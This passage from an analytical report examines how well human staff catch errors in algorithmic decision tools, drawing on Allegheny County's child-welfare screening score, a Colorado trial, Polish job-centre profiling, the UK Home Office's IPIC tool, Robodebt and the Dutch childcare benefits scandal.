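| Score shown as 11 to 15, and correct or too high | about 30% |
| All reports labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Reports labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

In the first two rows, staff investigated about twice as often when the tool had underestimated the risk. The two rates would be the same if staff had followed the score. When the correct score would have carried a mandatory label, staff investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even if the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

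Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the mistaken mandatory labels, so they still investigated more than half of those families. Below the highest scores, overestimates made little clear difference to their decisions. Overestimates may be harder to correct because a call rarely proves that a child is safe, while an alarming detail is a good reason to investigate.

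Staff also overrode 34% of all mandatory labels, counting both right and wrong ones. Unless about 40% or more of the labels were wrong, most of the overridden labels must have been calculated correctly. Overriding a correct label was not necessarily harmful, because the score and the decision were about slightly different things, as with young defendants in Virginia. A family can be at high risk in the long run and still not need a visit about this particular call, for example because another social worker visited last month.

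"Wrong" here means only that the tool miscalculated its own score. De-Arteaga and colleagues checked whether the decisions were sensible by looking at what happened after an investigation. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that call workers had found families with real problems, although opening a case is also a judgement by staff.

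The recalculated scores are also imperfect because the researchers used later records, and details of a case, such as who the suspected abuser is, can change after the call. If an investigation led to changes that raised the recalculated score, it would look as if the call worker had spotted a risk that the tool had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the false zeros, but the changes could explain some of the pattern.

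### What staff knew that the score did not reflect

Besides the score, call workers had the caller's account, which the tool's first version did not use, and the county's records, which they could search themselves. The fault affected the tool's searches but not the records, so a worker who opened the file could see the history that the tool had counted as zero.

This independent information is probably the most important condition for correcting an error. The NHS breast-screening readers could also see the whole image, but nothing drew their attention to the cancers the software had left unmarked. In Allegheny County, the call gave workers a reason to look further.

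Access to the records would not have protected families from every error. If a clerk had entered another man's prison sentence in a father's file, the score and the worker's judgement would both have relied on the false record. Only the caller or somebody who knew the family could have exposed the mistake. The second version of the tool also uses the type of allegation as an input. That may make the score more accurate, but it leaves call workers with less information that the score does not already reflect.

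Workers can also interpret the same record differently from the software. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience helped too, since these workers had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. They ask whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of plant operators. Staff also had time to check the records and the authority to disagree.

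The supervisors' effect is harder to judge because the study did not measure it. Workers could reject a mandatory label with a supervisor's approval, but getting approval made rejecting a label more trouble than accepting it. A supervisor might notice something the worker had missed, or might approve the request without checking it. In Skitka's flight task, a second person made no difference.

The tool showed workers a score without the reasons for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have found the fault if they had seen the inputs, but they might also have trusted the list of inputs and stopped opening the files. Nobody has properly tested any of these explanations, because the researchers could only study what had already happened.

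### Racial disparities

Staff could still harm black families if they corrected errors more readily for white families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign of this. After the tool came into use, staff investigated more of the highest-risk cases among both black and white children, though the increase was slightly larger for white children.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff decisions with what those decisions would have been if they had been based on the score alone. The county then sent the researchers better data, and they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The new figures cover reports where staff had discretion.

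| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff reduced the racial disparity that a rule based on the score alone would have produced, but their decisions were about as unequal as before the tool was introduced. The rule would also have investigated 58% of all children, more than staff did, and investigating more children can easily widen the gap in percentage points. This does not explain the whole difference, because Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the rule, compared with 16% under staff decisions.

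A smaller gap does not prove that decisions were better, because the two groups of children may not have needed investigations equally often. The original analysis found the score alone more accurate than staff, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the new data, staff were more accurate, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a clear conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that accuracy here means predicting the tool's own target, which staff are not trying to predict.

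Evaluations that the county cites are more favourable to the tool. A Stanford team estimated that the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32% after the tool was introduced, but the result was not statistically significant. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) used a different method, and the county's summary of an earlier version reports a significant reduction of 46%.

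The Stanford evaluation covered a later period, from October 2019 to March 2021, after the county had changed both the tool and its policies. These changes may explain why the evaluation found a larger reduction than Stapleton and colleagues did, but they also make it difficult to say how much of the reduction came from the score. Two of the three researchers who wrote the other paper helped design the tool.

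### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly chose which families would have a score available. The trial included 4,681 children.

In this county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports. A team first heard the full allegation. If the family was in the treatment group, someone then looked up its score. The score predicted removal from home within two years and did not factor in the new allegation. The team then discussed the case until it reached a unanimous decision. Before the trial, staff had practised with examples in which following the score would be wrong, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse where the child had a low score because they had no history.

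The researchers used hospital visits to measure harm, because child-welfare records partly reflect the agency's own decisions. They combined six types of visit, including injuries, avoidable emergencies and exposure to drugs, into one index.

| Outcome | Effect of making the score available | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Combined harm index | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Hospital visits for injuries | 21% lower | 0.068 |
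| Urgent hospital visits | 13% lower | 0.112 |

These results are promising but not conclusive. All six types of visit became less common, but none of the individual changes was significant at the 5% level. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six types in advance, but not the way they combined them. A simpler count of visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.100), and removals and repeat reports did not change significantly.

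Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall or high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. Children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate also had somewhat fewer hospital visits for harm later, though this result was borderline.

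Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history and let them focus on what had changed. Teams with the score were slightly more likely to write words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" in their notes. Almost all the benefits came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes showed signs of uncertainty. But the researchers cannot rule out that any reminder to think about family history would have worked just as well.

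The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimate from simulations that staff who had the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison.

The evidence on disparities is also weak. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50% to 80%, but none of the changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant combined result because of an error in the statistical code, and the county's summary still lists the reduction as significant. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring black children less often than teams without it, at rates closer to those for other children, but the trial included only 170 black children.

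### Did staff distrust every score?

Workers who ignored the tool out of algorithm aversion would also have appeared to correct its errors. The correct score summarises records that workers can read for themselves, so their decisions would match it better than a miscalculated one even if they never looked at the screen.

Staff in Allegheny County gave the tool some weight. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that the corrected model would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71%, with a sharp rise in the month it was introduced. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. The supervisor rule may explain some of this rise, because it made investigating the easier choice. But staff also investigated fewer low-scoring families, to whom the rule did not apply.

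The Colorado results are also evidence that staff did not completely distrust the score, because a score that everybody ignored could not have reduced injuries. This argument is weaker if the reduction was partly due to chance.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to show more directly how staff use scores. Caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that it gave too much weight to the past and did not reflect the family's circumstances. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, but Wildeman found no resistance to the tools on principle.

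The same arguments could justify rejecting a correct score as easily as a wrong one. The most likely explanation is that staff gave the scores some weight, but usually less than the call and the file. They could therefore make the right decision without noticing that a score was wrong. That protects the child in that case, but the agency does not learn from it that its software is broken.

### The tool today

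Allegheny County still uses the tool, according to the undated web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services). Since its second version, the model has predicted only removal from home, as the county explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). But the web page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. A call worker who reads the score as a direct measure of harm may give it too much weight.

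The second version also changed how overrides work. If the score is above 17 and a child in the family is 16 or younger, the county investigates unless a supervisor gives written reasons not to. At launch, this rule applied to 24% of reports. If the score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the tool recommends no investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the first version, so their results cannot show whether staff correct as many errors under these rules.

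More agencies may soon adopt such tools. In *The Number That Knocks*, an article in a newsletter critical of them, PMC Intelligence Desk (2026) reports that the federal government has offered up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 for child-welfare agencies to test predictive software. It also reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination by the Allegheny tool has been open since 2022 without public findings.

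## Job-centre profiles and immigration recommendations that are rarely changed

Call workers in Allegheny County rejected about a third of the tool's mandatory labels. Clerks in Polish job centres could also reject a computer's result, but they changed fewer than one in a hundred. It is hard to tell whether the clerks were obeying automatically without knowing how often the computer was wrong.

The UK Home Office has a tool that recommends immigration cases for officials to act on. The evidence on it is more about its design than about how officials behave. Officials reportedly have to explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one.

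### How Poland sorted unemployed people

After the financial crisis of 2007, Polish job centres tried to become more efficient, partly by using an algorithm to decide what kind of help each unemployed person should get (Niklas, *Profiling the unemployed*). The government was also computerising much of its administration. Such projects were meant to improve services and make government more accountable, according to *E-government in the welfare state* (GISWatch, 2016), a chapter by the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation.

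Poland's labour ministry introduced profiling in May 2014. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers into a computer. According to Eticas Foundation's *Polish Ministry of Labour and Social Policy profiles unemployed people*, the 24 questions measured the person's "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market". Distance depended on circumstances such as education, disability and time out of work. Readiness depended on things like what the person was doing to find a job.

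The software then assigned the person one of three profiles. *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*, a short summary by the British campaign group Privacy International, lists job placement, vocational training, apprenticeships and an activation allowance among the kinds of help that depended on the profile.

| Profile | Intended for | Help available |
|---|---|---|
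| I | People likely to find work with little support | Mainly job placement, sometimes career advice or money to start a business |
| II | People who needed more support | Nearly all programmes, including training and subsidised work |
| III | People the system considered furthest from work or least ready for it | A few special programmes |

The system put about a third of unemployed people in the third profile. They had no right of appeal, and the rules excluded them from most programmes that help people into work, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a journal article on the system.

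Suppose a woman has spent six years caring for her mother in a village with no bus service. Her long absence from work and her address count against her, and the software puts her in the third profile. She wants to train as a bookkeeper, but the clerk cannot offer her a course unless the profile changes.

The clerk might have good reason to change it. Like a call worker in Allegheny County, the clerk has spoken to someone and may have learned things the score does not reflect. The woman may have mentioned, for example, that a cousin can drive her to town, or that she kept the accounts for a local shop while caring for her mother.

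### Why clerks left the profiles alone

In October 2015, Panoptykon published *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a detailed study in which it criticised the system's secrecy and argued that its criteria led to discrimination (summarised in Panoptykon Foundation, 2016). The study is also the best-known source for the finding that clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. Clerks had little time, were unsure how the method worked and feared having to justify a change.

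Only some of these reasons amount to automation bias. A clerk who is too rushed to think about the woman's answers may follow a wrong profile without noticing. A clerk who doesn't know how the software works may assume it has taken the woman's experience into account. But a clerk who knows the profile is wrong and keeps quiet to avoid trouble with a manager has not been misled by the computer. Training that clerk to recognise the software's mistakes would achieve little unless the office also made it safe to correct them.

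The secrecy made corrections harder to defend. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the ministry did not publish the tool's operating rules or consult other public bodies, employers, unions or civil society groups about them. A clerk who did not know how many points the woman had lost for her address could hardly explain why the software had given it too much weight.

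Clerks may still have had more influence than the figure suggests. In many areas the computer's result was final, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, but elsewhere the profile was only one part of a broader assessment, and staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person wanted. They would not necessarily have needed an override to do so. A clerk who knows or guesses which answers lead to the second profile can prompt the woman towards them or record a vague reply as one of them. The software then produces the profile the clerk wanted, and the office's records show that the clerk agreed with it.

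The override figure does not show how often clerks quietly adjusted the answers. Doing so can help one person, but the ministry never learns that its questions are producing bad profiles, and people with stricter clerks get no such help.

### How profiling ended

According to AlgorithmWatch, civil society groups and Poland's data protection authority had criticised the system before it started. Poland's human rights commissioner later challenged it in the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal ruled that parliament should have set out in legislation which personal data the system could use, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. The government abolished profiling in 2019.

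The ruling was about who had the authority to write the rules, not whether clerks were reviewing the profiles properly. The end of the system is therefore not evidence that clerks reviewed them poorly.

There were good reasons to worry about the rules themselves. In a case study of the algorithm, Mazur found discrepancies between the law and the software, and concluded that some of them reflected political decisions that went far beyond adapting the law for a computer. Bovens and Zouridis described this shift of power from the official at the counter to the people who design the system. A clerk could at best soften the effects of the designers' decisions for one person at a time. Niklas recommends that governments consider how much discretion a decision requires, and how it could affect people's rights, before they automate it.

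### The Home Office's recommendations

The Home Office's tool is called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). In 2023 someone made a freedom-of-information request about how it worked, and complained to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), about what the Home Office had withheld. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) quotes the Home Office's description of the tool at length.

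IPIC follows rules that the Home Office wrote, and the tool does not learn from data. Each rule searches a large pool of immigration records for those that meet certain conditions and suggests an action. The tool lists the results in order of priority, and managers can narrow them to suit their own priorities. An official then accepts a recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not. Before IPIC, staff spent time searching for their next case.

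Privacy International analysed documents the Home Office had disclosed. The training materials refer to recommendations about people on immigration bail, deportations (which the Home Office calls "returns") and the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens stay if they lived in Britain before Brexit took full effect. The group also reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one.

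Privacy International concludes from this that the design pushes officials towards accepting the tool's recommendations, and fears that busy officials will approve them without proper review. The conclusion is plausible, but it is inferred from how the tool works. The training materials cannot show how often officials accept a recommendation they doubt.

The Home Office told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It said a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect an irregular migrant. After accepting a recommendation, staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system before it is carried out.

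Accepting a recommendation may take more time and effort than it appears to on the IPIC screen if the official then has to enter the accepted action elsewhere. The extra step offers another chance to notice a mistake, but an official who has already accepted the recommendation may treat that step as routine data entry.

The lack of a target for acceptances is only partly reassuring, because a manager who expects an official to clear 60 cases by lunchtime still discourages them from stopping to write an explanation.

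The Home Office also disputes how much IPIC influences decisions. It says the tool recommends which cases to work on next, and never whether to grant an application or bail. The complainant thought the training guide showed that the tool was used more broadly. The Commissioner read all the withheld material and agreed with the Home Office. He also let the department withhold the remaining passages, because they could help people avoid immigration enforcement.

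The two accounts may be compatible, because IPIC could recommend that an official review someone's bail conditions without suggesting what the conditions should be. Such a recommendation still affects the person concerned, who may face enforcement action this month while someone in the same position waits for years. Officials also cannot use the reject button to correct an omission error, because no recommendation appears when a rule wrongly leaves out someone whose restrictions should have been lifted.

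The Commissioner's decision concerned access to information, so it did not settle whether officials review the recommendations carefully or whether the tool complies with data protection law. On 18 August 2025, Privacy International asked the ICO to examine the legal question in *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, which also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, another algorithm used in immigration enforcement. Computer Weekly reports that the group had earlier complained successfully about the GPS tagging of asylum seekers.

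### When rejecting takes longer than accepting

An invented example shows how much unequal effort could matter. An officer has four hours to deal with 60 recommendations and doubts 20 of them. Recording an acceptance takes one minute, while recording and explaining a rejection takes ten.

Rejecting those 20 recommendations would take 200 minutes and accepting the other 40 would take 40, which takes up all four hours available. This leaves no time to read any of the files, which the officer must do to know which recommendations are doubtful.

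If the officer reads each file for *s* minutes, reading takes 60*s* minutes in total. Accepting everything takes another 60, and each rejection adds nine minutes to that. The largest possible number of rejections is therefore

(240 − 60 − 60*s*) / 9, rounded down.

| Reading time per file | Rejections the officer has time for | Doubtful recommendations accepted | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
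| None | 20 | 0 | 67% |
| 1 minute | 13 | 7 | 78% |
| 2 minutes | 6 | 14 | 90% |
| 3 minutes | 0 | 20 | 100% |

This officer can reject fewer recommendations when reading the files more carefully. With three minutes for each file, the officer accepts all 60 recommendations despite doubting a third of them. A manager who saw only the agreement rate might wrongly conclude that the tool was excellent or that the officer had stopped thinking.

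If a rejection took only two minutes, the same officer could read each file for two minutes, reject all 20 doubtful recommendations and finish with 40 minutes to spare. Making acceptances take ten minutes as well would equalise the effort, but the 60 cases would then take ten hours, not counting the time to read the files. An office that did this without hiring more staff would probably get hurried explanations for every decision.

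Real officers can also leave doubtful cases until the next day, write a one-line explanation, or save their ten-minute rejections for the recommendations that would do the most harm. Their doubts may be mistaken, in which case running out of time prevents some harmful overrides. Written explanations can also reveal a faulty rule and discourage officers from rejecting recommendations on a whim.

Evidence from other settings suggests that extra effort discourages people from overriding a system but does not always stop them. In the experiment with 2,784 people described earlier, participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took more work. But call workers in Allegheny County still rejected many mandatory labels, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Fear of having to justify a change could help explain why the Polish clerks changed so few profiles,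 but nobody tested whether they would have changed more if doing so had been easier.

### What a low override rate can show

Clerks in Poland kept the software's profile in more than 99% of cases. This does not show that they deferred to the software, because they might have chosen most of the same profiles themselves. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the formula's recommendations in 70% of the cases where the judge had not seen them. To measure the software's influence in Poland, researchers would have needed some clerks to choose a profile before seeing the software's.

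The override rate sets an upper limit on how many mistakes clerks corrected. If they had changed 100 profiles out of 10,000, which is slightly above the actual rate, they could have corrected at most 100 wrong profiles.

| Wrong profiles out of 10,000 | Highest possible correction rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 100% |
| 500 | 20% |
| 2,000 | 5% |

If 2,000 profiles were wrong, clerks corrected very few of them, leaving at least 1,900 in place. If only 50 were wrong, clerks may have caught every one, but they must also have changed at least 50 correct profiles. The correction rate could also be zero in every row, because clerks could have made all 100 changes to correct profiles.

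Outsiders struggled to find out which row was closest to the truth. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), point out that because access to such algorithms is restricted, it is often unknown whether their designers applied the statistics correctly or used reliable data.

Even with full access, it would be hard to say which profiles were wrong. If the woman in the village is still unemployed two years later, that could be because the third profile was right about her or because it kept her off the bookkeeping course. A fairer test would offer the wider range of help to a random selection of people in the third profile and see whether they found work more often than the rest. If they did so much more often, the system had been withholding help from people who could have used it.

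For IPIC, experienced caseworkers could review a random sample of records without seeing the tool's recommendations and decide what action, if any, each case needed. The sample would have to include people the tool had not selected, or it would miss the omission errors. In its 2023 freedom-of-information reply, which the ICO quotes, the Home Office said it already checks a random sample of data from its rules every year. Those checks would help measure the tool's errors only if the checkers ask whether the action suited the person, as well as whether the software applied the rule correctly.

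## Benefit debts and fraud flags in Australia and the Netherlands

Clerks in Polish job centres rarely changed the computer's result, but they did meet the person it described. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government largely stopped having officials check suspected overpayments before it demanded the money back. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials still reviewed suspicious claims, but they did not know why the software had flagged a claim, and they interpreted the law as allowing no leniency.

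Automation bias explains very little of the Australian case and probably only a small part of the Dutch one. Ministers, senior officials and judges made the choices that caused most of the harm, and some continued after others had warned them.

### How annual pay became a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so recipients must report their income every two weeks. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* describes how the Department of Human Services compared these reports with pay records from the tax office. The tax records showed only yearly pay, so the department used income averaging, which spreads a year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights.

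If the tax records showed more income than the person had reported, the system treated the gap as a possible overpayment and sent a letter asking for an explanation. If the person did not reply, or could not produce payslips, the system averaged the annual figure, recalculated each fortnight's benefit and raised a debt for the difference. The burden of proof fell on the recipient, who sometimes had to show years later that the department had not overpaid them. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, the scheme covered financial years as far back as 2010–11.

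Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in a warehouse from July to December, loses the job, and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no income for her 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those 13.

The size of her debt depends on the benefit rules. In this illustration, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300.

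| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight at work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight on benefits | A$500 | A$150 |
| Benefit due over those 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$1,950 |

The system tells her she owes A$4,550, although the department paid her exactly what the law allowed.

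Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it goes wrong when earnings vary, as they often do for people who move on and off benefits. In an Austaxpolicy article, an expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission points out that students are especially exposed to these errors because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

The method can also miss a real overpayment. If a man on the same benefit earned A$2,600 in each of two fortnights and reported neither, the department would have overpaid him A$1,000. But averaging turns his A$5,200 into A$200 a fortnight, which is below the A$300 threshold, so the method detects no debt.

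### The check that officials used to make

The department had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. Officials chose which mismatches to pursue, looked through the person's file and could ask an employer for payslips. An official who phoned the warehouse would have learned that the woman's job ended in December. Officials sometimes used averaging then too, but far less often.

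These checks took staff time, and the department handled about 20,000 such cases a year. At its peak, Robodebt sent about 20,000 letters a week. The Social Services Minister had proposed the scheme as a budget measure in 2015, and it could only work on this scale if officials stopped investigating most cases individually.

Without a reviewer, the decisions are only as accurate as the software. This software's method was unreliable for people with irregular incomes, who were also the most likely to receive a letter because irregular income produced the mismatch.

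The scheme largely shifted the work of checking to recipients, who were badly placed to do it. An official could require an employer to supply records, but a former casual worker might have to ask a café for them as a favour, and the café might have closed. Some recipients had moved and never received the letter. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the early letters did not include the phone number of the team that handled these cases.

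A recipient who did not respond therefore had the same outcome as one who owed the money. Suppose the system sends 1,000 letters, 400 of them to people who owe nothing, and half of those 400 find their payslips. The department would still raise 200 false debts. Its records would show that these 200 people had not disputed their debts, which could easily be mistaken for agreement.

### Who knew that averaging was unlawful

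Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised in 2014 that the proposed use of averaging did not fit the law. In early 2015, officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said it would not. The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had changed. He rejected the finding.

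Recipients who appealed sometimes won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says many decisions by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal struck down income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. The tribunal's first-level decisions were unpublished and settled only the case in question, so the department could cancel one person's debt and keep sending the same letter to everyone else.

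In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that averaging alone could not support a debt. The department never asked for a final version. The government did not stop relying on averaging until November 2019, when it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was unlawful.

Officials who dealt with cases had also noticed the problem. A compliance officer told the Royal Commission that in 2017 she had warned senior officials that averaging was producing false debts. She had drawn the right conclusion from the contrary evidence, as human overseers are supposed to do, but her warning did not change the scheme.

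The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement Prime Minister Albanese issued the day the commission's report appeared. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, had expected to explain how such an unreliable method became part of a government scheme. She was startled by the "myriad of other ways" in which it had failed the public, according to the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Her inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

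### Repayment and accountability

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The Federal Court judge who approved the first class-action settlement in 2021 gave similar figures of at least A$1.76 billion and about 433,000 people. Both totals are what the government claimed. It had collected about A$750 million, which it agreed to refund.

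That settlement added A$112 million in compensation. Evidence from the Royal Commission led to a new claim, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Holding individuals responsible has been slower. The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations and, in a sealed chapter, referred some people for possible civil or criminal action, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025 after its inspector criticised how it had handled the matter.

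The Royal Commission also recommended a body with the power to monitor automated decisions. Such a body could have checked how many debts were based on averaging alone and how many of those were overturned on appeal. But the department already had legal advice and tribunal decisions against the scheme, so the monitor would also have needed the authority to stop it.

### The Dutch risk model

Dutch parents who work or study can claim an allowance for much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on what the parents expect to earn and spend, and settles the final amount later. Parents get the money quickly, but an ordinary mistake can leave them with a debt at the end of the year.

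From 2013 the authority used a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. The model learned from earlier cases that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and scored each new application. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so a foreign parent could attract more scrutiny than a Dutch parent whose application was otherwise identical. The tax authority did have a reason to check the residence status of some foreign applicants, because the right to the allowance can depend on it, but it could check this from a residence permit. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality to predict mistakes or fraud was unlawful and discriminatory. The next year it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

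Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official who reviewed a high-scoring application received no information about why the score was high. The official therefore could not tell whether the score came from a real inconsistency, such as a claim for more hours of childcare than the provider offered, or from the parent's nationality and income. Unlike the Allegheny call workers, who could compare the score with the call, the Dutch official had only the flagged file and had to work out what might be wrong with it.

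A close search of a family's childcare paperwork will often find a fault, because a year's records include contracts, invoices, timesheets and bank statements, and few families keep all of these perfectly. If officials look harder at files with high scores, they will find more faults in them, and training the model on those faults will reinforce its high scores for similar files. Nobody can tell how strong this effect was without checking a random sample of low-scoring files equally carefully.

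### Full repayment and unheard parents

The model was used to select whom to check, but the amount a family had to repay depended on how the tax authority read the law. For years, the authority read it as requiring parents to return the entire allowance for the year if they could not prove that they had paid all of their own share of the childcare bill.

Suppose childcare costs €11,000, of which the allowance covers €10,000 and the parents owe €1,000, but they can prove they paid only €900 of their share. Under a proportionate rule, the authority would recognise €10,900 of costs, reduce the allowance to match and reclaim about €91. Under its actual rule, it would have reclaimed the full €10,000.

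The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could take the circumstances into account. It later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. Before the 2019 ruling, officials who thought €10,000 was absurd for a €100 gap needed discretion more than a better risk score, but they had none under the authority's policy or the court's rulings.

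In 2017 the National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 families who used the same childminding agency. The authority had stopped their allowance on suspicion of fraud before establishing what each family had done. It asked them for evidence without making clear what was missing, so a parent who might have cleared up the matter with one bank statement didn't know which one to send. It then took far too long to deal with their objections.

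Much of what happened to these families did not involve the risk model. The suspicion began with human investigators on a special anti-fraud team, who picked out the agency and treated its customers as a group. The team was set up in 2013, after news broke that organised criminals from Bulgaria had defrauded the Dutch benefits system and politicians demanded a tougher approach. The authority also labelled some parents as having acted intentionally or with gross negligence, often on thin evidence. Parents given this label lost the right to an ordinary repayment plan.

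As in Australia, someone inside the organisation saw the problem. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly toward the agency's customers and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the tax authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also blamed ministers, the courts and parliament itself, which had passed the strict legislation. The government resigned the following month, having already promised at least €30,000 to each wronged family. Tens of thousands of families have since received compensation.

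### Was it automation bias?

Most Robodebt debts cannot be examples of automation bias, because the software raised them without an official reviewing the result. The payslips that would have disproved a debt were with the employer or the recipient.

Nothing suggests that senior officials ignored the legal advice and tribunal rulings against the scheme because they had more faith in a computer, although one could argue that trusting the scheme over this evidence was a kind of automation bias. They had promised savings, and admitting that the method was unlawful would have cost money and damaged reputations. The false debts came from dividing annual pay by 26, and clerks with calculators would have produced the same debts more slowly.

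The Dutch reviewers are more likely to have shown automation bias. They received a file with a high score and no reasons, and some of them probably treated the score itself as evidence. But this is a guess, because no published test measured how often they corrected the system's errors, and the experiments with Dutch civil servants came only after the scandal.

If the authority had checked applications at random, foreign parents would have faced fewer checks, which would have removed a serious injustice. But under the law as it was interpreted, every family caught with a missing €100 would still have owed €10,000. If the authority had instead kept the model and made repayment proportionate, it would still have discriminated in choosing whom to check, but far fewer families would have been ruined.

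The remedies differ too. Australia needed an official who would investigate before raising a debt, and a department that stopped when its lawyers told it to. The Netherlands already had enough officials to look at the files, but they needed to be given the reasons for a high score, required to hear the parents and allowed to keep the consequences of small mistakes small. Training them to be more sceptical of computers would not have met any of these needs.

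Automation did make a difference to the scale of the harm. An overworked clerk applying a bad rule can wrong a few families a day, but when software applies the rule, thousands of people may have paid debts they didn't owe before the first appeals succeed.

### New Zealand's new powers

Opposition politicians in New Zealand cited Robodebt in May 2026, when Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill under urgency, a procedure that speeds up debate. The act lets the Ministry of Social Development use automation across the welfare system. The ministry defines an automated decision as one made without substantial human involvement. It said the changes would not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026).

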